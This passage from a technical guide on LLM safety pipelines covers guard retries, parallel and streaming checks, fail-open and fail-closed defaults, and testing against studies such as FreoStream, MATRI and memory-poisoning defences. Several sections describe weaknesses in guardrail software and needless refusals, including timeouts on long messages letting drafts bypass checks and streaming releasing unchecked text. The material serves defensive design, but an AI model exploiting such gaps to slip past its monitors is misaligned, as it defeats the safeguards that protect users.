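ReGuard's estimates of its ability to recover were also too high. In the driving test, it detected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery strategy would fail. Its biggest drawback for most builders is that training it requires a simulator that reliably models the consequences of each action. A health service, for example, would struggle to simulate what patients do after reading a reply.

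### When the attempts run out

A retry limit is useful only if the builder also decides what happens when the pipeline reaches it. TRIAD ends the task before the tool runs, but its published algorithm still returns the agent's last revision unchecked. This is harmless for a tool call that never runs, but in a chatbot the returned text could itself be the harmful answer. A builder who adapts the algorithm for a chatbot has to make sure the user never receives the unchecked revision.

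*Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) describes a protocol that tests whether a model's answer to a question about cause and effect follows from its own reasoning. If a judge finds a contradiction, the model tries again with the judge's criticism in its prompt and has to set out its reasoning in more detail. Recent models averaged 1.8 retries, and GPT-3.5 averaged 3.4. After five failed attempts, the protocol returns the one the judge criticized least severely.

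Using the rejected draft with the mildest criticism makes sense for causal judgement. The judge checks consistency without access to the correct answer, so a rejected attempt may still be right, and a wrong one loses only a mark on a test. But a draft that failed a safety check may injure someone. If all three drafts recommend an overdose, even the least dangerous is unsafe, and the one with the mildest criticism may be the one whose danger the evaluator underestimated.

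In the retry example with *p* = 0.9, 54% of requests still have no accepted draft after three attempts, and in 98% of those, all three drafts are harmful. If the pipeline sends a fallback for these requests, the chance of a harmful release stays at 22%. If it returns the best failed draft instead, the chance rises to at least 75%, not far below the 90% expected with no evaluators.

A rule that combines scores for safety and other qualities can select an unsafe draft even when a safe one exists. Raheem's revision loop stops once a word reaches a minimum fairness score, but it returns the word with the highest combined score for fairness and fluency. Suppose the minimum is 0.7 and both qualities count equally. A word with 0.3 for fairness and 1.0 for fluency scores 0.65, while one with 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.60. The loop returns the first word, although only the second meets the fairness minimum.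 A safety pipeline should choose only among drafts that passed every safety check. Returning the best earlier attempt is reasonable if the earlier attempts failed only on style or length.

If no draft is safe, the pipeline should send the fallback for that route, such as a fixed template, or pass the conversation to a person. The log should record whether the pipeline ran out of retries or never received a verdict, because a missing verdict points to a technical fault. The pipeline should remove the failed drafts from the conversation history, or the generator may repeat them in its next reply.

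The limit should apply to the conversation as well as to each message. Otherwise, a user who receives a fallback can send the same request again and get three more attempts. With *p* = 0.9, sending it three times raises the chance of a harmful answer from 22% to about 41%.

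## Running the checks on time

Suppose triage takes 50 milliseconds, the generator takes 2,000 to write a draft, and three evaluators take 120, 300 and 700. The user's wait depends on which of these steps overlap.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in sequence | 50 + 2,000 + 120 + 300 + 700 | 3,170 ms |
| Evaluators in parallel | 50 + 2,000 + 700 | 2,750 ms |
| Evaluators in parallel, triage during generation | 2,000 + 700 | 2,700 ms |

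Running the evaluators in parallel saves 420 ms because the pipeline waits only for the slowest one rather than for the sum of their times. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, which documents a gateway between applications and their models, describes the same rule.

The slowest evaluator is therefore the one to speed up. Cutting its time from 700 to 300 ms would save 400 ms, while removing either of the other two would save nothing. A delay in a faster evaluator also doesn't slow the pipeline if that evaluator still finishes before the slowest one. If the 120 ms evaluator takes 500 ms on one draft, a parallel pipeline takes no longer than usual, while a sequential one takes 380 ms longer.

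Long delays are a bigger problem. Suppose that the pipeline allows each evaluator one second, and each overruns on 1% of drafts. If the overruns are independent, at least one of the three verdicts is late on

1 − 0.99³ = 3.0%

of drafts, or about 2,970 a day in the invented health service. With ten evaluators, the figure is 9.6%. Overruns often have a common cause, such as a busy server or a very long draft. Fewer drafts are then affected, but each is likely to lack several verdicts at once.

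### When checks can run in parallel

NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends running checks in parallel when they mostly wait for an outside service, such as a model on another server, and no check changes data that another uses. Checks that need a lot of local computing may gain nothing from this, because they compete for the same processor. NVIDIA also suggests running checks one at a time during development, which makes faults easier to trace.

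Checks that alter the text can interfere with other checks. Suppose a privacy filter masks telephone numbers and a rule requires every crisis reply to contain a helpline number. If both start from the same draft, a draft with a helpline number satisfies the rule, but the filter masks the number and the user receives a crisis message without it. Running the two in sequence solves this only if the filter goes first.

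NeMo Guardrails has two engines for running checks, and they differ in how they handle checks that rewrite text. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the faster engine, IORails, runs all input and output checks in sequence if any of them rewrites text, and it logs a warning. With the full-featured engine, LLMRails, the builder has to choose sequential mode. The toolkit switches to LLMRails automatically when a configuration contains something IORails cannot run, so adding an unrelated feature can remove the automatic sequencing. Builders can use a setting that requires IORails, and the toolkit then reports an error instead of switching.

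The *Quickstart* for OpenAI's Guardrails library describes two separate stages of checks. The "preflight" stage runs before the model call and can mask personal data, and the input stage runs alongside the call.

### Starting the answer before triage finishes

NVIDIA calls this speculative generation, and offers it as an experimental feature of IORails. It works as follows:

1. The input checks and the generator start at the same time.
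2. If the checks finish first and find the message unsafe, the engine cancels the generator and sends a refusal. If they find it safe, the engine waits for the draft.
3. If the generator finishes first, the engine holds the draft until the checks return a verdict, and discards it if the message is unsafe.
4. The output checks then examine the draft as usual.

The time saved is the shorter of the two running times, which is 50 ms in the example. However, the system wastes the work of generating text for messages that the checks then block. In NVIDIA's example of a service where 2% of requests are unsafe, the other 98% get faster answers.

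A blocked message usually wastes less than a full answer, because the engine cancels generation as soon as the checks block the message. In the invented health service, triage flags 2,930 messages a day. Cancelling each answer after 50 ms would waste about two and a half minutes of generation a day, out of more than 55 hours. With a slower triage model that takes 1,500 ms, the waste would rise to about 73 minutes, but every unflagged message would be answered a second and a half sooner. Speculative generation is therefore most useful when triage is slow. A customer who rents the generator will normally pay for the prompt even if the answer is cancelled, and should check whether the provider also charges for the cancelled answer.

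When a check fails, the pipeline can safely discard a draft, but it cannot undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email. OpenAI warns that input checks run in parallel by default in its library for building agents, so the model may already have used a tool by the time a check blocks the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends finishing the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. A builder could also let the agent start writing but hold every tool call until the check passes.

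Speculative generation conflicts with a triage stage that chooses the generator's restrictions. The generator cannot follow a self-harm protocol or answer only from approved documents until triage has determined that the message needs that restriction. IORails has the same problem with input checks that rewrite the message, because the model would receive the original text instead of the rewritten version. It therefore turns speculative generation off when it finds such a check.

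A builder could start every message on the normal route and restart the generator when triage picks another. The 97,070 unflagged messages would then each finish 50 ms sooner, and the flagged ones would take 2,750 ms as before. But the pipeline would have to guarantee that it never releases the first, unrestricted draft to someone whose message triage flagged, even if triage crashes or the restart fails. That is a serious risk to accept for cutting response time by less than 2%. Starting the generator early makes more sense when the triage model is slow. The pipeline can safely begin other work before triage finishes, such as searching the approved documents.

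### Releasing the answer in pieces

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. Checking the full draft prevents this, because the user sees nothing until the draft is complete and every evaluator has passed it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a small timing test with 20 requests to GPT-4o. The first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. However, the streaming version released text before checking it, so part of the gain came from weaker protection.

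A compromise is to check the answer in chunks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* lists four settings for this, with their current defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `enabled` | False | Allows streaming when the pipeline has output checks |
| `chunk_size` | 200 tokens | Sets how much new text each check covers |
| `context_size` | 50 tokens | Sets how much of the previous chunk the check reads again |
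| `stream_first` | True | Releases each chunk before checking it |

If streaming is turned on and the other settings are left alone, the pipeline shows text before checking it. When a check fails, the user has already received up to 200 new tokens, or roughly 150 English words, more than enough to state a dangerous dose. The engine then stops the stream and sends a JSON error message. The application has to recognise that message, remove the text from the screen and show a fallback. Otherwise the user is left with an answer that breaks off partway, perhaps just before a warning.

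With `stream_first` set to False, the user receives only chunks that have passed. Suppose the answer in the timing example has 400 tokens and the generator produces one every 5 ms. Checking a chunk takes 700 ms whatever its length, and the pipeline checks one chunk at a time while the generator continues.

| What the evaluators check | First words appear | Last words appear |
|---|---|---|
| The full draft | 2,750 ms | 2,750 ms |
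| Chunks of 200 tokens | 1,750 ms | 2,750 ms |
| Chunks of 50 tokens | 1,000 ms | 5,900 ms |

With 200-token chunks, the first words appear a second earlier and the last ones arrive no later. With 50-token chunks, the generator fills a chunk every 250 ms, so the 700 ms checks fall further behind with each chunk. To keep up, each chunk must take at least as long to write as to check, which here means 140 tokens or more. NVIDIA's suggested settings fit this pattern, with 300-token chunks when the checks come first and 50-token chunks when the text comes first.

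The overlap helps the evaluator judge a sentence that runs across two chunks. With the defaults, the second check reads tokens 151 to 400, while the user receives only tokens 201 to 400. Each check after the first therefore reads a quarter more text than the user receives.

Even with fifty tokens of overlap, each chunk gives the evaluator much less context than the full draft would. An answer may name a medicine in its first paragraph and give the dose two paragraphs later, so the evaluator may receive "two tablets every four hours" without the medicine's name. Giving each check all the text so far would solve this, but the evaluator would have to reread the early parts repeatedly. Checking in chunks also doesn't work for rules about the whole answer. If every crisis reply must contain a helpline number, the evaluator cannot establish that the number is missing until the answer ends. It is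 safer for a program to put the number at the top.

Streaming also limits what the pipeline can do with a rejected draft, because it can regenerate a draft that nobody has read but cannot take back text the user has already seen. Software from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Traefik and Portkey (another gateway company) varies widely in how it handles rejected drafts.

| Software | What output checks do when the application asks for streaming |
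|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, default order | Check each chunk after releasing it, and stop the stream if it fails |
| NeMo Guardrails, checks first | Release only the chunks that pass |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Run alongside the stream, so harmful text may appear briefly |
| Traefik | Hold the complete answer until every check passes, which ends streaming |
| Portkey | Run after the stream ends and only report the result |

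Portkey's checks can block or retry an answer when streaming is off, but when streaming is on, the application must take any action itself. A team that turns on streaming to make its chatbot feel faster could therefore disable its last safeguard, even if it leaves the checks unchanged.

The pipeline can use a different method on each route. In the invented health service, it could stream replies to the 97,070 unflagged messages in checked chunks. For the 2,930 flagged messages, it could hold each reply until the full draft has been checked, because a complete check matters more there than a delay of a second.

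Frequent checks need not take much computing. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) describe a check that learns what safe text looks like and flags text that differs from it. They built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, so that the check and the generator share a graphics processor and work at the same time. In their tests on workloads of 5,000 prompts, checking every 20 tokens added less than 6% to the running time. Only a builder who runs their own generator can do this. The check may also flag text that is unusual but harmless, so a health service should test it on questions about rare illnesses.

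### A second check while the text streams

A check that judges unfinished text often stops harmless answers, because it cannot know how a sentence will end. "How to overdose" looks dangerous at the last word, even if the answer goes on to explain how to prevent one. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, add a second check that predicts the rest:

1. A small guard model, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, judges every token as the generator produces it.
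2. When it flags a token, a second version of the same model summarises how the answer will probably continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict.
3. The first check carries on in the meantime. The system blocks the answer only if the second verdict is also unsafe.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table shows averages for GPT-4o over four kinds of attack and four sets of harmless but sensitive questions. FreoStream also retrains the first check, and the middle rows show the effect of each change separately.

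| System | Successful attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Retrained first check only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Second check only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
| Both (FreoStream) | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed about three quarters of the needless refusals, and the retraining accounted for the drop in successful attacks. Adding the second check to the retrained model let slightly more attacks through, as expected, because the system blocks only when both checks agree. With DeepSeek-R1, FreoStream cut refusals from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.4%.

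FreoStream also did better than the guards that read complete answers, so checking a stream can be at least as accurate as checking a finished draft. But those guards were trained differently, and the sensitive questions come from benchmarks designed to provoke refusals. The gains with larger guard models are harder to judge because the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model refuses 16.7% of harmless questions in one table but about 11% in the two main tables.

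The running time was close to that of the original guard model, but a user could still read an unknown amount of harmful text before the second verdict arrives. The generator keeps going during the second check, which may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A builder who copies the design for a health service should stop showing new text at the first flag and resume if the second check clears it. Harmless answers that were flagged would then pause briefly, and harmful ones would stop where the first check flagged them.

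### When a verdict is missing

An evaluator can time out, crash or return something the pipeline cannot read. The pipeline then either fails open, releasing the answer anyway, or fails closed, withholding it.

The health service has 2,970 late verdicts a day. If 200 drafts a day are harmful, as before, and only one of the three evaluators can detect the fault in each, that evaluator is late on 1% of them, so failing open releases about two extra harmful answers a day. Failing closed prevents this but withholds nearly 3,000 harmless answers a day.

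Sending the draft to the evaluator a second time makes the choice easier because, if the delays are independent, the share of drafts with a missing verdict falls from 3% to 0.03%, or about 30 a day. Retries do not help when the evaluator is down or the draft is too long for it, and failing open is more dangerous in those cases than on average. If the dose evaluator is down for an hour, the pipeline releases every wrong dose in that hour, and an attacker who learns that long messages cause timeouts can bypass the check at will.

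The best choice depends on how much harm the evaluator is there to prevent:

| What the evaluator checks | If the verdict is missing | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, self-harm, emergencies | Retry once if time allows, then fail closed | The template for that route, or a person |
| Unsupported claims, personal data | Retry once, then fail closed | A fallback that suggests another source |
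| Tone and style | Fail open and log it | The answer |

A pipeline that fails closed should still offer help to someone in danger. IORails has a standard refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", which would be a poor reply to a person in crisis. If triage fails, the pipeline can treat the message as flagged and give a restricted answer with the crisis line.

Builders need to know what their software does by default when a check cannot run, because the names of the modes can mislead. The default mode in OpenAI's Guardrails library is called "fail-safe", but it fails open, meaning that a check that cannot run returns the same result as one that found nothing wrong. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of what can stop a check from running, so a typo could disable a check for months without a visible fault. The alternative, "fail-secure", raises an error that the application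 can handle with a fallback. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out or is unavailable.

Traefik fails closed when a check returns an error. It cancels the other checks and sends the application a server error, which the application has to replace with a useful message. One of its sample configurations sets a 30-second timeout and two retries for a check. If Traefik retries after a timeout, a user could wait 90 seconds before seeing an error message.

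Unreadable verdicts are easier to overlook than crashes. Traefik's examples block a message if the guard model's reply contains the word "unsafe". An empty reply or a refusal to discuss the subject does not contain that word, so the message passes. The pipeline should require an explicit pass and treat everything else as a missing verdict. It has to match "safe" as a whole word, since "unsafe" also contains those letters.

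NVIDIA recently fixed several faults of this kind. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails stopped IORails from counting an unreadable safety verdict as a pass, and made its streaming output checks fail closed when a check breaks down. A separate service for running checks used to return a pass when the requested checks could not run, but now returns an error. The next release, 0.24.1, added support for reading the replies of the Nemotron 3.5 guard model. A builder who changes guard models should therefore confirm that the pipeline can still read the verdicts, and should disconnect each evaluator in a test environment to see what the user receives.

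Overload can also prevent a verdict. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.iorails* gives limits of 256 non-streaming requests in progress and 256 in the queue, after which the engine rejects new ones. At 100,000 messages a day and 2.75 seconds each, the health service has about three in progress on average. It would reach the limit only in an extreme surge or a serious breakdown, but many users would then need the fallback at once.

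### Cancelling the remaining checks

Under a veto rule, the pipeline can cancel any evaluators still running once one fails the draft. Traefik does this, and NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager* documents the same behaviour for parallel checks in IORails.

In the timing example, the three evaluators run for a total of 1,120 ms per draft. If the fastest one rejects the draft after 120 ms, cancelling the others saves 760 ms of that total and lets the pipeline start a new draft 580 ms sooner, but cancelling saves nothing if the slowest one rejects it.

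Cancelling saves little overall because most drafts pass. With the error rates used earlier for the veto rule, three evaluators stop about 6,070 of the health service's 100,000 drafts a day. Even if the fastest evaluator rejected all of these, cancelling would save only about 4% of the evaluators' running time. Services that face many attacks would save more.

Cancelling the remaining checks when one fails can hide the most serious fault. Suppose that a draft is rude and also recommends an overdose. If the tone evaluator finishes first, the feedback to the generator mentions only the tone, and the next draft may be polite and still recommend the overdose. A pipeline that sends dangerous drafts to a nurse and rude ones back for a rewrite would wrongly send this one back for a rewrite. The pipeline should wait for the evaluators of serious harms before acting, even when a minor fault has already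 stopped the draft.

Cancelling on errors causes a similar problem. If the tone evaluator crashes and the pipeline cancels the dose evaluator as a result, the pipeline can no longer fail open on tone, because the dose check never finished.

The lost verdicts also make joint misses harder to interpret. In the earlier example, two evaluators each miss 10% of harmful drafts and jointly miss 5.5%. If one is slower and the pipeline cancels it whenever the fast one vetoes a draft, the log contains the slow one's verdicts on only those harmful drafts that the fast one missed. Its catch rate then looks like 45% instead of 90%.

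A slow evaluator that missed 55% of all harmful drafts, independently of the fast one, would produce the same record. The builder therefore could not tell from the record whether the slow evaluator is inaccurate in general or makes the same mistakes as the fast one. A more accurate evaluator might help in the first case, and a different kind of evaluator in the second.

The service can keep most of the saving and still collect this evidence by acting on the first veto but letting the remaining evaluators finish in the background for a random 10% of stopped drafts. That would cover about 600 drafts a day, about 20 of them harmful, and use at most 0.4% of the evaluators' normal running time. People would still have to label those drafts, and a sample of the drafts that every evaluator passed, to find the joint misses.

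The log should mark a cancelled check as cancelled, not as passed. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* shows how to get a list of the checks that ran, with each one's decisions and whether it stopped the request. A builder who also records each check's start and finish times can see which one usually keeps users waiting.

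## Testing the whole pipeline

Each stage can pass its own test while the pipeline as a whole fails, so a builder needs three rounds of tests:

1. Test each stage alone. Run triage on labelled messages and check the routes. Give the generator messages whose route is already correct, so that triage errors do not affect its drafts. Give the evaluators a fixed collection of good and bad drafts.
2. Test the pipeline end to end. Send complete conversations through with every stage running, and score only what the user receives.
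3. Repeat the end-to-end test with one stage removed at a time. The change in the results shows what that stage adds when the others are present.

The builder has to decide what removing a stage means. Without triage, the pipeline could send every message down the normal route or give every message a restricted answer, and the two choices would produce different results. The generator has to stay, but the builder can remove its restrictions. Everything else, including the models and the test messages, should stay the same.

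Changing one thing at a time is also useful within a stage. Noora Health is a non-profit organisation whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month from Indian families on WhatsApp. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, compare four versions of its triage, each with one change from the version before:

| Version | Emergencies caught | F1 |
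|---|---|---|
| A language model decides, using a list of danger signs | 56.5% | 0.606 |
| The model decides, using clinicians' detailed rules | 83.7% | 0.689 |
| The model only extracts symptoms, and a program applies the rules | 81.0% | 0.706 |
| The model also extracts details such as the stage of pregnancy | 81.0% | 0.702 |

The clinicians' rules account for nearly all of the improvement. The last two changes had no measurable effect on accuracy, although they make errors easier to trace. If the team had compared only the first and last versions, it could easily have credited the new design with a gain that came from the rules.

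### Choosing the test conversations

The end-to-end test needs three separate sets of conversations:

- Ordinary conversations, drawn at random from real traffic, show how often the pipeline stops harmless answers, how good its answers are and how long users wait.
- Borderline conversations include harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, such as a nursing student's question about overdoses, and messages whose risk is unclear.
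- Harmful conversations include people in danger, requests for dangerous help, and reasonable questions that the generator tends to answer dangerously.

A combined score would depend on how many conversations each set contains, so the builder should report the three results separately.

None of these conversations should have been used to train a model, improve a prompt or set a threshold. All wordings of one message should go into the same set, either tuning or test. Jagga and colleagues used 342 messages to improve their prompts and kept 427 for the test. Repeated runs on the first group gave an F1 of about 0.77, but no version scored above 0.71 in the test, so the first figure was too high an estimate of the system's performance on new messages. One batch of messages went only into the test set, which may explain part of the drop.

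Uncertain labels also limit what a test can measure. Two clinicians labelled all of Noora Health's messages and disagreed on 17% of them. The senior clinician's label then counted as the correct answer. When experts disagree this often, some of the pipeline's apparent errors are matters of judgement. It helps to also report results for only the messages on which the experts agreed.

### What to report

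| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Harmful releases | Share of harmful conversations in which the user received a harmful answer |
| Harmless answers stopped | Share of harmless conversations that ended in a refusal, a fallback or an unneeded template, separately for ordinary and borderline ones |
| Quality | Experts' ratings of correctness and completeness, compared with the generator's answers without the pipeline |
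| Delay | The median wait and the wait for the slowest 5% of messages, including retries |
| Retries | Average number per message, and the share of messages that reached the limit |
| Results by group | All of the above for each language and each large group of users, with the number of conversations |

A pipeline that refused everything would have no harmful releases, so the first result means little without the second.

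The number of conversations matters most for the smaller groups. Noora Health's results by language are based on 40 to 127 messages each. About a third of the test messages were emergencies, so a group of 40 would contain roughly 14, and one more missed emergency would lower the sensitivity measured for that group by about seven percentage points. Jagga and colleagues found no significant differences between two of their systems in any language, but with so few messages they could have missed large differences.

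### Removing triage and retrieval from MATRI

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually complete test of MATRI, the maternal-health assistant with English-only templates. The test used 781 real questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, which pregnant women in India had sent to a WhatsApp service that could not yet answer free text.

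GPT-4-Turbo answered the questions alone, with triage, with retrieval from approved guidelines, and with both. Gemini Pro then scored the answers from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on up to 14 criteria.

| Criterion | Generator alone | With triage | With retrieval | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 1.39 |
| Recognising emergencies | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Admitting uncertainty | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.23 |
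| Completeness | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.74 |
| Replying in the user's language | 1.24 | 1.83 | 1.24 | 1.31 |

The complete system did best on correctness, emergencies and uncertainty, while the generator alone gave the most complete answers. Testing all four combinations also showed that the stages affect each other. Retrieval made correctness slightly worse without triage but improved it with triage, so a builder who tested retrieval only on its own might have rejected it.

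Jha and colleagues attribute the poorer language scores to the English templates. But the final system sent only 17 of the 781 questions to a template. Even if each of those scores had changed by the full two points, the average would have moved by only

2 × 17 / 781 = 0.04.

Adding triage to the generator alone worsened the language score by 0.59, and adding it to retrieval improved correctness by 0.18. The templates could only have caused changes this large if the tested versions used them much more often than the final system did. The versions with triage may also have had different instructions, or passed extra information such as the stage of pregnancy to the search. The table shows that the complete system did better on several criteria, but not how much of the gain came from sending messages to templates.

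The English templates were still a serious fault, because some of them were meant for women in danger. A test of triage alone would have missed it, because triage performed similarly across languages, catching 86.7% of emergencies in English, 88.0% in Hindi and 87.0% in Assamese.

To test triage more closely, experts created 150 patient profiles, and the team generated a message from each. The system caught 78 of the 90 emergencies and raised 9 false alarms among the other 60 messages. It caught 95.6% of the emergencies that needed help immediately, but only 77.8% of those that needed care the same day. An emergency counted as caught if either triage or the generator escalated it, so these figures do not show how many emergencies triage missed.

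Experts also reviewed the 17 real questions that received a template. All four emergency templates were appropriate. The other 13 templates refused questions the system had classified as off-topic. Two of these refusals were wrong, including one to a woman whose vaguely described pain might have been a crisis. The paper's report of no missed emergencies among the emergency templates is uninformative, because a missed emergency would not have received one.

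### The limits of a model as judge

The first version of the judge agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised answers that admitted uncertainty, rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong. Jha and colleagues improved it by supplying the retrieved passages and telling it to check claims against them instead of relying on its own knowledge.

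They then compared the judge's scores with those of three medical experts on 59 answers. On correctness, the judge differed from the experts' average by 0.29 points. A judge that gave every answer a perfect 1 would have done almost as well, differing by about 0.32, because the experts rated most answers highly, with an average of 1.32.

A better measure is weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement. For correctness, it was 0.31 between the judge and the experts and 0.45 among the experts. For quality of communication, it was only 0.045 and 0.14, so even the experts agreed little on what good communication was.

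Jha and colleagues use the judge to compare versions and rely on experts for the final safety assessment. This is sensible, but the judge can also distort comparisons if it gives higher scores to one version's writing style. Experts should therefore rate some answers from every version, without being told which version produced them.

### Adding checks is not the same as removing them

Some pipelines also check the material that passes between stages. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepResearchGuard, which protects systems that search the web and write long reports. It checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. It stops the work if it finds a severe problem in the request, plan or report. Otherwise it revises the material and passes it on.

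Huang and colleagues tested it on 828 harmful and harmless requests with five models. The defence success rate, which measures how often the system deals with harmful material, rose by 16.5 percentage points on average. With o4-mini, they added the checks one after another:

| Checks running | Defence success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request and plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
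| Request, plan and sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

The count for the request check includes problems that a later check would also have caught, which helps make it appear most important. The same happens with the earlier pair of evaluators, which each miss 10% of harmful drafts and jointly miss 5.5%. Whichever one the builder adds first seems to stop 90% of harmful drafts, and the other seems to add only 4.5 percentage points. Removing either one from the complete pipeline lowers the share of harmful drafts stopped by the same 4.5 points.

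In the table, removing only DeepResearchGuard's last check, the report check, lowers defence success by 3.6 points. Each of the other three checks would need its own test with the rest still running.

Reports should also state what each rate is a percentage of. Huang and colleagues' percentages match whole numbers of requests only if the total is about 830, so both rates seem to be shares of all requests, harmful and harmless together. If half of the requests were harmless, a needless-refusal rate of 6.5% would mean the system refused 13% of the harmless ones.

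The results for each stage are more useful for deciding what to repair. Across the five models, the request check missed 33% to 45% of the problems it should have caught, the report check missed 41% to 61%, and the plan check missed only 10% to 15%. The source check missed at least 65% of harmful sources.

### How many trials a rare harm needs

Experts found no serious safety problem in the 59 MATRI answers they rated, but a test without failures can still leave room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. It is approximately

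3 / *n*.

If a pipeline has no failures in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%. In the invented health service, which gets 1,000 risky messages a day, that could mean ten harmful answers a day. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises it to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of ten messages provide much less evidence than 300 different messages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated test with 10,000 runs based on just two scenarios, in which a user tries to get information about self-harm or suicide. Every model was safe nearly all the time, but this is strong evidence only about those two scenarios.

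### Simulated tests and real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues compare simulated tests with an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash's conversational model can include crisis contacts in its reply, while a separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with similar help.

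The simulated tests used the model without the classifier or the banner, so they did not test the pipeline. In one of them, Ash gave potentially harmful answers to 6.2% of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Two other tests were too easy to show differences between the models.

The audit covered the whole product. A language model read each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. It flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had already detected 456 of these. Psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash's own reply had included crisis contacts in 77 of those. In the other three, which all involved self-injury, the user received none.

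The failure rate depends heavily on the denominator:

| Three failures among | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% |
| The 800 flagged conversations | 0.38% |
| The 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed | 3.8% |

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%, but many of the 800 conversations involved no risk. The 3.8% is more useful for judging how well the model backs up the classifier, because it covers only the cases where the classifier failed.

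The audit could still overlook conversations that the flagging model missed, so psychologists who didn't know the earlier verdicts reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random. They found no failures, which means the failure rate across all conversations is plausibly at most about 0.5%. But only six of the 600 conversations involved a risk, so the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% among people at risk.

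Random sampling is a slow way to study rare harms. If 1% of conversations are risky, finding 300 of them means reading about 30,000. A builder can write or simulate 300 much sooner, include situations too dangerous to wait for, and test the system on them before launch. In the studies by Areias and colleagues and by Basu and colleagues, simulated patients allowed a controlled comparison, but models handled real messages much worse than results on scripted scenarios had suggested.

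Real conversations show how often a risk occurs and how people describe it. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis contacts. Few test writers would have thought of such a code. Neither written tests nor real conversations replace a deliberate search for weaknesses, such as the paid attacks on Anthropic's classifiers, because ordinary users are not trying to defeat the pipeline.

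The audit was large, but it included only people who had agreed to share their data, and it did not cover other dangers such as delusions. Providing crisis contacts is also only part of a good response.

### Faults of assembly

Components that work separately can fail when connected. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later treats as fact. All the test conversations were harmless, to measure the defences' side effects in normal use.

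One defence filtered memories after the agent retrieved them. When Bhowmik stacked all four defences, each wrapped the next, and this filter could no longer reach the memory store. It raised an error on every question, so Bhowmik noticed and fixed the fault before the reported runs.

Five other faults produced believable numbers instead of errors:

- The code counted a defence's failed calls as passes.
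- Some verdicts and answers came from a different model than the baseline's. The change of model caused 2.9 of the 4.4 percentage points of lost accuracy that Bhowmik had first blamed on the filter.
- The memory software put the current date into its instructions, so the same conversation could produce different memories on different days.
- With the original model and settings, the agent stored only 82 memories from a conversation that later produced 309.
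- A program that recognised refusals by stock phrases marked 17 correct refusals as failures.

Bhowmik now checks the log of every run to confirm that each call went to the intended model, each message passed through the memory step, and each defence returned exactly one verdict on each item it screened. A safety pipeline can use the same kind of count. If 1,000 drafts go to three evaluators, the log should contain 3,000 entries, each marked as a verdict, a failure or a cancellation.

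End-to-end scores can also hide a faulty stage. The memory filter had no detectable effect on the agent's accuracy, but it withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. An annotator examined 50 of the withheld memories, and according to the final labels, only two were withheld for good reason. Most of the others made no difference to the answer, but the filter could do more damage in a service where a single memory, such as a record of an allergy, is essential.

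Small effects are hard to measure because results vary by chance between runs. Two of the defences never intervened, yet with them installed, accuracy on one conversation differed from the baseline by as much as nine points. Before removing any stage, a builder should run the unchanged pipeline several times to see how much the results vary.

### Upkeep after launch

New slang, new users and model updates can all make an old test misleading. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, describe a system that updates its own safety rules in four steps:

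1. It runs both its specialised rules and a general safety check on new conversations. If only the general check raises an alarm, the specialised rules may have a gap.
2. A model writes variations of those conversations to look for related weaknesses.
3. The system broadens, narrows or adds rules.
4. It compares F1 before and after, and restores the old rules if the score has fallen.

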